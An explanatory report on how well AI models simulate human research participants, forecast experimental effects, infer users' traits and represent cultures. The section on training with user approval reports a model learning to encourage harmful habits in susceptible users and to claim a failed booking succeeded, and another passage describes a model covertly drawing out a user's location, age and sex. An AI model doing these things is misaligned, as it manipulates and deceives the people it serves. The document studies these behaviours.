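The accuracy of predictions about field experiments also varies by topic. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments. GPT-4 chose correctly about 78 percent of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies outside Western countries.

In his commentary on the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. This suggests that the model and the people make partly different mistakes. Bickley also highlights a test of misuse, in which Ashokkumar and colleagues examined whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Most safeguards focus on preventing models from writing such posts,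 and a model that refuses to write one may still rank existing ones.

### Whether the sizes are right

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz. Researchers could correct for this error by halving every prediction if it were the same everywhere.

In other studies, models underestimate effects instead. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used data from thousands of tests in which a website showed different readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and its predictions recovered only 39 percent of the effect seen in human readers. Halving the predicted effects would leave about a fifth of it. In one of the climate experiments that Shao and colleagues reconstructed, people's beliefs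 about what others think also changed more than those of the simulated participants in any of the five models, and in at least one model the simulated participants' beliefs moved in the wrong direction. A correction that works for one kind of study can therefore make predictions worse for another.

Researchers can also ask a model directly how large an effect will be, without simulating participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with much newer models. She gave them the plans that economists had registered for real studies, nearly all of which were randomised, and compared the forecasts with results that first became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

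GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, made 862 forecasts of results from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than three percentage points on a yes-or-no question that half of people would answer yes to anyway. The differences between its forecasts were also roughly the right size. When one forecast was larger than another, the measured effect was larger by 86 percent of the difference on average. For Claude Fable 5, the figure was 90 percent. If every forecast were twice the measured effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

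Vivalt's figures imply that Astra scores 0.47 on the skill measure introduced earlier, where always predicting zero scores 0. GPT-5.1, an older model, scores 0.25 on the same papers. Predicting the average effect of the other papers scores 0.13. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human results, which no forecaster could predict.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked them for a range that would contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time. The sixth, GPT-5.1, was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result only 65 percent of the time. The ranges were generally wider for results that were harder to predict, so a council could use them to decide which of its plans most needs a real trial.

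These are the most impressive results so far, but the sample is selective. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but only 1,459 could be matched closely enough to a published result and expressed in standard units. Studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast, and a long description may contain clues about what the researchers expect. A few papers account for much of the total error. In case some results had leaked into the training data, Vivalt removed the papers that each model forecast best, up to about half of the papers. Every model still forecast the remaining papers better than a prediction of the other papers' average effect did.

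We can't tell from these results whether asking a model directly for a forecast works better than having it simulate participants, because Vivalt's models, studies and method all differ from those of Ashokkumar and colleagues. Direct forecasting may work better because the model can use what it has read about experiments, including how often their results fall short of what researchers hoped for. A model playing a participant has no obvious way to use that knowledge.

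### Predicting the whole spread of answers

Models have done much worse at predicting the full spread of survey answers, which anyone replacing a survey needs, than at predicting differences between averages. SimBench, a benchmark by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, combines 20 datasets ranging from moral dilemmas to economic choices. A model must predict what share of a group of people chose each answer. The best model scored 40.80 out of 100 in the October 2025 version.

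The score starts from the distance between the predicted and actual shares, which is half the sum of the differences. It then compares this with the distance for a prediction that splits people evenly among the options:

score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model's prediction ÷ distance of the even split)

Suppose 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of residents choose the four answers to a question about the water charge. An even split would be 25 percent for each, so its distance from the actual result is (25 + 5 + 10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 30. A model that predicts 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent has a distance of (20 + 10 + 7 + 3) ÷ 2 = 20, and scores 100 × (1 − 20/30) = 33. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything worse than an even split scores below zero.

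The model in this example puts the answers in the right order, and its predicted shares correlate with the real ones at 0.95. It still gets a low score because it greatly overestimates the share of people who will choose the most common answer. This is one reason a model can score low on SimBench and still achieve a high correlation in the *Nature* study. Another is that an error in the spread of answers often appears in both conditions of an experiment and cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other.

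The score of 40.80 is for models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Hu and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model size, but letting models reason for longer before answering did not help.

Researchers can also test whether simulated data would lead a scientist to the same conclusions as human data. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 take part in dozens of experiments from psychology and management. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a letter persuades homeowners but annoys tenants. The simulations also produced significant results where the original studies had found none.

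Percentages like these depend heavily on which studies researchers include. Among the 156 hypothesised comparisons in the *Nature* archive, 60 percent of the human results were not significant, so always predicting no effect would have been right 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right on 58 or 71 percent, depending on how Shao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of its predictions.

HumanStudy-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, reconstructs 12 well-known studies from start to finish, including the order of the trials and the original statistical analysis. It defines a simulated participant as a model plus the instructions that tell it whom to play, since changing either can change the result. A failure may therefore come from the instructions, in which case better ones might fix it.

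### Training on human answers

Predictions can also improve when a model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on what people did in earlier experiments. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After fine-tuning, their strongest model's predictions matched the distributions of human answers 36 percent better in studies entirely absent from its training. This is strong evidence that some patterns in human answers carry over from one experiment to another. But better predictions of answers do not guarantee better estimates of treatment effects. Li and Ji found that examples from similar respondents improved individual predictions but made estimated effects worse.

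Records of individual answers are often unavailable. For 63 studies, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) constructs virtual respondents from published summary statistics and trains a model on them. This makes many more studies usable, but a model cannot learn how one person's answers relate to each other from a table of averages.

The best-known fine-tuned model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025 as a model of human cognition. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and the participant's earlier choices. It predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did in nearly every experiment, and still predicted well when the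 researchers changed the story around a task.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed that description. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas Centaur could repeat 256. It could also give response times of a thousandth of a second, which is too fast for any person. When researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the correct answers to the original task, whereas a person would have chosen A.

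These failures show that Centaur does not share the limits that shape human thinking, and that it sometimes ignores a task's instructions. It still predicts well. A participant's earlier choices contain a lot of information about the next one, and a system can use that information without making decisions as the participant does. This may not matter to the council if its question resembles the experiments in the training data. If the question is new, a model that predicts choices without making decisions as people do is more likely to fail, and the council will get no warning.

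### Predicting particular people

The predictions so far have mostly concerned groups, but Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 individuals, each of whom had given a two-hour interview. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the simulations reproduced participants' answers to a long-running US social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent.

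Such a simulation of a real person is often called a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Toubia, Peng and colleagues tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins took part in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without information about the person.

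The figures of 85 percent and 0.20 measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A simulation can score high on accuracy by giving the answers that nearly everybody gives. The correlation is high only if the simulation predicts who will answer higher or lower than other people. The tasks also differed. An interview about somebody's life covers much of the content of a social survey, whereas the twins had to react to new situations. Someone who wants to influence a person would need to predict such reactions.

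Twins might still be useful for polling if their errors averaged out. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the American polling organisation created twins of members of its survey panel and had them answer three surveys from the first four months of 2026, the largest of which used 6,700 people. Pew titled its report "Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really". Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions from the January survey on which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or both came within five percentage points of the human results on average. More than half are about Donald Trump or disputed policies such as asylum and abortion, on which a person's party is a good guide to their answer. The two models succeeded on different questions, so a pollster could not rely on either without already having the human results. An error of five points would also be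 too large to call a close vote.

Predicting reactions to social media posts is closer to what a manipulator would want to do. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested 27 models on the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to 56 invented posts. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, the models correctly predicted whether someone would like, dislike, share or comment on a post, or do nothing, 70.7 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common reactions would have been right 79.3 percent of the time.

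The researchers then limited the choice to like or dislike and averaged the accuracy for each, so that always guessing "like" would score 50 percent. The best models reached about 65.5 percent, so they predicted who dislikes what better than chance, but not by a lot. More detailed profiles of the participants barely helped.

### Too uniform, too typical and too rational

One error that recurs across models and methods is that simulated people vary too little. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had GPT-3.5 answer questions from a large project that repeats psychological experiments. On some questions about politics, economic preferences and morality, nearly every run gave the same answer, as though the question had a correct one. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but SimBench suggests one cause that may persist. Training models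 to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. A helpful assistant should usually give its best answer every time, but simulating a population requires reproducing the range of answers its members would give.

Too little variation in simulated answers can also distort the size of an effect. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to compare studies that use different scales. If a letter raises support by 0.3 points and real answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.3. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 0.3 points give a standardised effect of 0.6. Low variation also makes tiny differences look statistically significant, which may explain some of the effects that appear in simulations but not in experiments.

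Models also exaggerate what is typical of a group. A model simulating residents may have nearly every pensioner worry about bills, although many have paid off their houses and worry about other things. Angelina Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that models playing members of a demographic group often resembled outsiders' ideas of the group more than its members' own answers, and that they made its members too similar to each other. A likely cause is that outsiders write much of the text about a group. The *Nature* study is somewhat more encouraging, because GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well across demographic groups. A model can predict an average effect correctly even when it stereotypes individuals. Bickley notes, however, that GPT-4 was more accurate for white and Republican samples in some cases.

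Models tend to treat people as more rational than they are. Suppose somebody can have £45 for certain or toss a coin to win £100. The coin toss is worth £50 on average, so a person who maximised expected winnings would choose it, but many people take the £45. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues compared models' predictions with human choices between thousands of gambles. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted choices that followed expected value more closely than people's real choices did. But when models inferred what somebody wanted from their choices, their inferences closely resembled human ones. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and their writing reflects this, so models may have learned the assumption from human text.

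More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* lists excessive rationality among the five distortions it found in 2025. In 2026, Shao and colleagues had a related problem when they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reconstruct an experiment in which groups of five had to share 30 facts spread among them. An AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 in the human groups. The simulated groups mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator, so the number could rise by only 2.76, and it rose by 1.02. Real people forget to mention things or assume that everybody already knows them, so the facilitator had much more to do in the human groups.

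That experiment was exploratory, and the human effect is uncertain (from about 1.3 to 4.5 facts). The simulation clearly hit a ceiling, though, and this problem could become more common as models improve, because a model that is better at a task has to perform further below its ability to imitate people who are bad at it.

### When simulated data count as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using simulated participants. The first is to try to make them lifelike enough to replace people, by improving the prompts or fine-tuning the model. This may be good enough for exploring ideas, but a simulation that matches past experiments can still get the next one wrong. The second is to combine simulated answers with some human ones and correct for the difference between them, which the paper argues for when a study is meant to confirm a claim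 about people.

Suppose the council has profiles of 10,000 residents, and a model predicts that their support for the charge will average 58 on a 100-point scale. The council asks 400 of them, chosen at random. Their real answers turn out to be seven points lower on average than the model's predictions for the same 400 people. The council subtracts seven and estimates support at 51:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those asked

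This works even if the model is badly wrong, because the council can use the 400 answers to measure the error. Using the model can make the council's estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how well the predictions track individual answers. If simulated answers cost almost nothing and the council gives them the best possible weight, the variance of its estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers and the predictions for them. With the twins' average correlation of 0.20, that factor is 0.96, so surveying 400 people would give about as precise an estimate as surveying 417 without the model. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be about as precise as surveying 784.

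The same calculation applies within each condition of an experiment. The correlation of 0.81 in the *Nature* study is therefore of little use for estimating how much this method would save, because it compares the average effects of different treatments, not the answers of different people. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions. They consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace human ones.

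Defenders of simulation reply that most research decisions don't need such guarantees. Researchers who can test only five of fifty letters, for example, now usually choose them by intuition. If a simulation leads them to choose a bad letter, they waste one of the five places, but the experiment on people will reveal the mistake. Jacy Reese Anthis, an advocate of simulation, also argues in Stanford HAI's 2025 article *social science moves in silico* that society is changing too fast for conventional studies to keep up. He expected another year of work to bring substantial improvements. Vivalt's results are consistent with his optimism about the models, although she asked them for forecasts instead of having them simulate people.

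The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. *This human study did not involve human subjects* also accepts simulations for exploration, including for deciding which published findings most need repeating. But it warns that a model's ranking of interventions looks more precise than it is. If a model ranks one letter third and another seventh, the difference may mean nothing, and researchers can only learn how large a gap in rank is meaningful by comparing such rankings with human results. The paper therefore asks laboratories to report how they used simulations during their research, together with the human results they eventually obtained.

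That would also help with a worry about the *Nature* study that taz quotes from the sociologist Josef Brüderl. He fears that if researchers publish simulated findings, later models will learn from them and produce more findings like them, until the literature mostly describes what models predict about people. Ashokkumar and colleagues' method depends on real people having answered the questions in those 70 experiments. If simulations replaced such studies, nobody could check whether the next model's predictions were right.

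## What AI systems infer about the person they are talking to

Most of the predictions in the last section started from a profile that researchers had supplied, but a chatbot usually has no such profile. If the widower asks it how to word a complaint about his water bill, it has to infer his age, his income and his dread of debt from what he writes. To influence him, it would also have to predict what sways a man like him.

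### Guessing who someone is

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine LLMs could infer eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8 percent) and least accurate on income (62.5 percent). In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. After commercial software deleted place names and similar details, GPT-4 still identified location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from about 86 percent.

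The researchers didn't ask the Reddit users who they were, though. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and writing down their own answers, and tested the models only on answers they were fairly sure of. The 85.5 percent therefore measures agreement with careful human readers about things those readers could work out. That agreement is impressive, because the readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for hard cases, and GPT-4 could do neither. But if the readers and GPT-4 both wrongly assume that someone who writes about engines is a man, the study counts GPT-4's answer as correct. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), which also relies on human judgement, found that the accuracy of GPT-4's guesses about Reddit users rose from 85 to 100 percent as its stated confidence increased.

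Results are less impressive when guesses are checked against what people report about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. After removing messages in which people described themselves, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B guess these three attributes. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The country score may be partly due to the filter, which looked for statements about age, gender, family, religion and ethnicity, and so could have let through a message asking about buses in Lagos.

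Llama's errors in this study followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as living elsewhere, often in the US or Britain, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An advertiser relying on these guesses would be right about many young Indian men but badly wrong about a Nigerian woman who writes software.

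A single conversation reveals even less. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a much newer model, about 7,500 conversations between real people and chatbots. They compared its guesses about the people with always choosing the most common group. Kimi did significantly better on only two of seven attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, while always choosing the most common group scored 59.7. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode to save money, which may have lowered its scores.

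These results are compatible because the datasets differ in how much they reveal about each person. Staab and colleagues took comments from forums where people often reveal personal details, and left out attributes that human readers could not infer. Zaman and Garimella used histories that had built up over months. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' data, a person might have discussed one controversial topic for a few minutes, which is too little for any reader to tell their marital status.

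A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One secretly tried to find out a user's location, age and sex, while the other played the user and was instructed not to reveal them. The first copy got 59.2 percent right. Real people might be less guarded than the simulated user, or quicker to find the questions odd.

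### Personality and mental health

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), an LLM interviewed participants and estimated their scores on all five. The estimates correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with the participants' scores on a standard questionnaire. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the LLM would place a person on the same side of the average as the questionnaire did 62 to 70 percent of the time.

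The participants rated the interview and the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two often disagreed about the same person. People's feeling that a description fits them is therefore a poor test of its accuracy. Personality is also much easier to infer from an interview designed to measure it than from a chat about something else. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) criticises earlier evaluations for relying largely on synthetic conversations or on labels from outside readers.

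*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one conversation, including clinical ones, without any trick to draw the user out. Such inferences are easy when somebody describes sleepless nights and panic attacks. Noticing depression in a man who writes only about his water bill would be harder, and more useful to a manipulator. Mood is harder still to study because it changes from day to day, so researchers would have to ask people how they feel at the time of writing.

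### Reading the estimate inside the network

A system may have information about its user that it does not express when asked. Researchers look for such information in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation (x) by a weight (w), adds the results and a constant (b), and converts the sum into a probability:

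probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of zero. The weighted sum is 2.5, which the probe converts to a probability of 0.92 that the user is over 64. To train the probe, researchers record the activations for many conversations with users whose ages they know, and adjust the weights until the probabilities fit those ages as well as possible. Training the probe does not change the language model. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they did not use for training.

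Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had LLMs write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its end, 5,120 per layer. The best probes were right for 94 to 98 percent of the conversations held back from training.

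The text alone is enough to produce such scores, so they don't prove that the model keeps track of who its user is. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on short sequences in the same conversations, without using Llama's activations, and it reached 92 to 98 percent. The imaginary users had instructions to make their attributes apparent, so these were easy to identify from the text. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

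Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real people, and after six turns of conversation the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82 percent of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations with two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the probes had to distinguish two groups of equal size, the best scores were around 70, with chance at 50. Activations seem to contain some information about real users, but much less than the early results suggested.

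### Changing the estimate

Researchers can also add a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model writes its answer, which is called steering. If the model uses this information about its user, the answer should change. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which group. With the probes that worked best for steering, it was right on 93 to 100 percent of the questions, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model first offered direct flights, but claimed there were none after the researchers set the user's status to low.

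This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy, because a classifier that only counts sequences of characters or words could not change the model's answers. But it doesn't show how much the estimate matters in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the attribute, and chose how strong to make the intervention. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a model that has information but does not use it. A probe could tell whether the name at the end of a message was male or female about 72 percent of the time, but the name had no effect on the answers, although wording associated with men or women did.

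*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found a strong influence in real conversations. In some applications, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different responses to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated this experiment and measured the size of the differences. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. The widower might therefore get different advice because he had been discussing debt, even if the system had inferred nothing about him.

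Some newer work looks for models' estimates of what users want as well as who they are. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses a model's beliefs about its user into a short list of numbers, which researchers can alter. Changing the user's apparent intent changed whether the model refused the same request. The method also found similar patterns in models from different developers.

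*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested whether probes can also find beliefs, using stories like the Sally test. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Probes on some of Mistral 7B's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words, predicted with more than 80 percent accuracy whether a statement about the milk was true from Noor's point of view. Steering these heads raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33 to 66 percent but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85 percent.

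In a second model, DeepSeek 7B, steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another. The share of stories in which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 percent, while Mistral's rose from 31 to 58 percent. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the probing with a model that processes video and also found heads that track what a character believes. Both studies used characters whose experiences appear in full in the model's input, and neither tested whether a model can track what its user believes.

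### Training a system on its users' approval

A system can also learn to treat people differently without researchers telling it what to look for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B to produce more of the replies that simulated users liked. Another LLM played the users and judged each reply. In one setting, the users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, often about a harmful habit they were tempted by.

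At first every user rewarded encouragement, and the model soon learned to encourage harmful habits. The researchers then made only a small share of users susceptible. These users still rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately. It did the same when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible, so apparently any cue that separated the two groups was enough.

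Training on user approval rewards a system for telling users apart. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, giving everyone encouragement earns two, and giving each user the kind of response they approve of earns all 100. The gain over sound advice alone is small, but training keeps rewarding it. Tests that average over all users will hardly register the harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent susceptible users.

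Safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. But in another setting, where the model was supposed to book tickets and the booking tool failed, the model trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

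All of these users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance how susceptible ones would react. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. But the model usually does not know who its evaluators are, so it cannot single out the gullible ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a few malicious users can spread false information to all of a model's users through their feedback. This supports the idea that a small minority can shape what a model learns, but in this case the minority was manipulating the model rather than being manipulated by it.

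### From a trait to a vulnerability

Suppose a leaflet with a false threat of bailiffs makes 10 percentage points more of the residents who dread debt pay early, but only 2 points more of everyone else. Dread of debt is then a vulnerability to this leaflet, and its size is the difference between the two treatment effects:

difference in response = effect on people with the trait − effect on people without it

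The leaflet's effect on early payment differs by 8 points between people who dread debt and others. If the leaflet raised early payment by 10 points in both groups, knowing who dreads debt would not help anyone choose whom to threaten, even if people who dread debt always paid earlier than others.

The studies of Reddit users, ChatGPT histories and personality compared a system's guesses with people's attributes, but did not measure whether people with those attributes respond differently to influence. Chen and colleagues measured how a chatbot's answers change with its estimate of the user, not how the user responds to those answers. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the susceptible users were simulated, and they responded differently only because the researchers had designed them to. Experiments on persuasion can test whether messages adapted to real people's traits work better.

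Knowing about a real vulnerability is much less useful when the system has to guess who has it. Suppose a fifth of residents dread debt, and a system classifies 70 percent of each group correctly. Only 37 percent of the residents it labels as dreading debt actually do, because the other group is much larger. The leaflet would raise early payment by about 4.9 points among residents with this label and 2.8 points among the rest. This difference of about 2.2 points compares with 8 points between residents who actually dread debt and those who don't.

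Detecting differences this small takes many participants. Researchers would need about 67,000 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 points at the usual level of significance, assuming equal numbers in all four groups (labelled or not, with or without the leaflet) and about half of people paying early. Under the same assumptions, they would need about 5,000 to detect a difference of 8 points. A company with millions of users could run the larger experiment much more easily than a university.

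A system that learns from people's reactions can also adapt to them without inferring a psychological trait. Williams and colleagues' model needed only a cue that predicted approval, and with real users that cue might be a topic or a turn of phrase.

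## Testing knowledge of cultures and forecasts of cultural change

The council of the dry town might ask an AI system whether residents think it rude to water a lawn during a drought, what share of them think so, or whether more will think so in five years. These questions test different kinds of cultural knowledge, so a system could answer the first correctly but not the second, or the first two but not the third. Researchers have tested AI systems extensively on norms and opinions, but hardly at all on forecasts of change.

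### Norms and everyday habits

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some of the best-known tests of cultural knowledge. BLEnD covers everyday life, with questions such as what time people in a region usually have dinner. CulturalBench has multiple-choice questions about 45 countries. NormAd describes a scene and asks whether somebody's behaviour is good etiquette in a particular country.

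Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and culture and invited other teams to enter their systems. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the best system averaged 94.8 percent on the new datasets. On short-answer questions, the best average was 59.5 percent, which GPT-4.1 matched with a simple prompt.

Multiple choice makes these questions much easier because each option comes from a different country. A system that can't name a typical Moroccan breakfast may still recognise the other three dishes as Swedish, Japanese and Bulgarian and rule them out. On Morocco, GPT-4.1 got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right but only 31 percent of the written ones in Arabic.

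But the written test probably understates what systems know. A program compares each answer almost word for word with the answers of a few local people, so a common answer that none of them gave counts as wrong. When one team had people grade the Persian answers, the scores were 18 percentage points higher than the program's.

The table gives the percentage of written questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the local language and in English.

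| Country | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 79 | 67 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66 | 54 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 65 | 58 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 39 | 47 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31 | 43 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41 | 60 |

Asking in the local language seems to help when a model was trained on a lot of text about daily life in that language. French people mostly write about their lives in French, while Irish people mostly write about theirs in English. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also scored lower on Ecuador in Spanish (53 percent) than in English (61 percent). Strict matching may lower some scores by penalising local variants of a word.

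All these figures come from the newly added datasets, for which local people supplied new answers. Two systems answered every question about China correctly on the older datasets, which have been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that this test data had leaked into the systems' training data.

A model can also know many facts about countries without knowing how the countries resemble each other. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries. In all eight, food showed little overlap between countries, as currency did, although neighbouring countries share many dishes and ingredients. The 80 people who ranked the topics for comparison also placed national dishes near the country-specific end, so people may make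 much the same mistake. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems might do better.

A model that knows a culture may not use that knowledge when it responds. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes the same kind of gap that Riemer and colleagues found between literal and functional theory of mind.

### The spread of opinion

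Researchers test whether a model knows how opinion is distributed within a country by comparing its answers with survey results. Esin Durmus and colleagues did this in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international polls. Many later studies use the World Values Survey, an international survey of views on religion, family and politics that has run since 1981.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models what percentage would choose each answer to 144 such questions. Their score allows for the order of the answers, so that confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" costs less than confusing it with "strongly disagree":

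alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is the smallest total movement along the scale that would turn the predicted answers into the real ones. Moving 1 percent of people by one option adds 0.01. In the earlier example, 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of residents choose the four answers and a model predicts 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent. The distance is 0.33, so the alignment is 1 − 0.33/3 = 0.89. The same prediction scored only 33 out of 100 by SimBench's method. An even split of 25 percent for each answer would score 0.75 on the alignment measure, so scores in the high 0.80s are less impressive than they look.

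When the prompt named no country, GPT-5's answers had an average alignment of 0.86 with answers from 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to those from the United States and Chile (both about 0.90) and furthest from those from Egypt and Myanmar (both about 0.79). Because the prompt didn't ask about any particular country, these figures measure whose opinions a model gives by default, rather than what it knows about each country.

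Naming a country in the prompt improves a model's alignment with it. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as somebody from China, its alignment with China rose from 0.835 to 0.895. Translating the questions into Chinese without naming the country raised it only to 0.860, and doing both raised it to 0.898. Across all the models, countries and prompts, translation improved alignment in more than 82 percent of cases, but it added almost nothing for GPT-5 when the prompt already named China.

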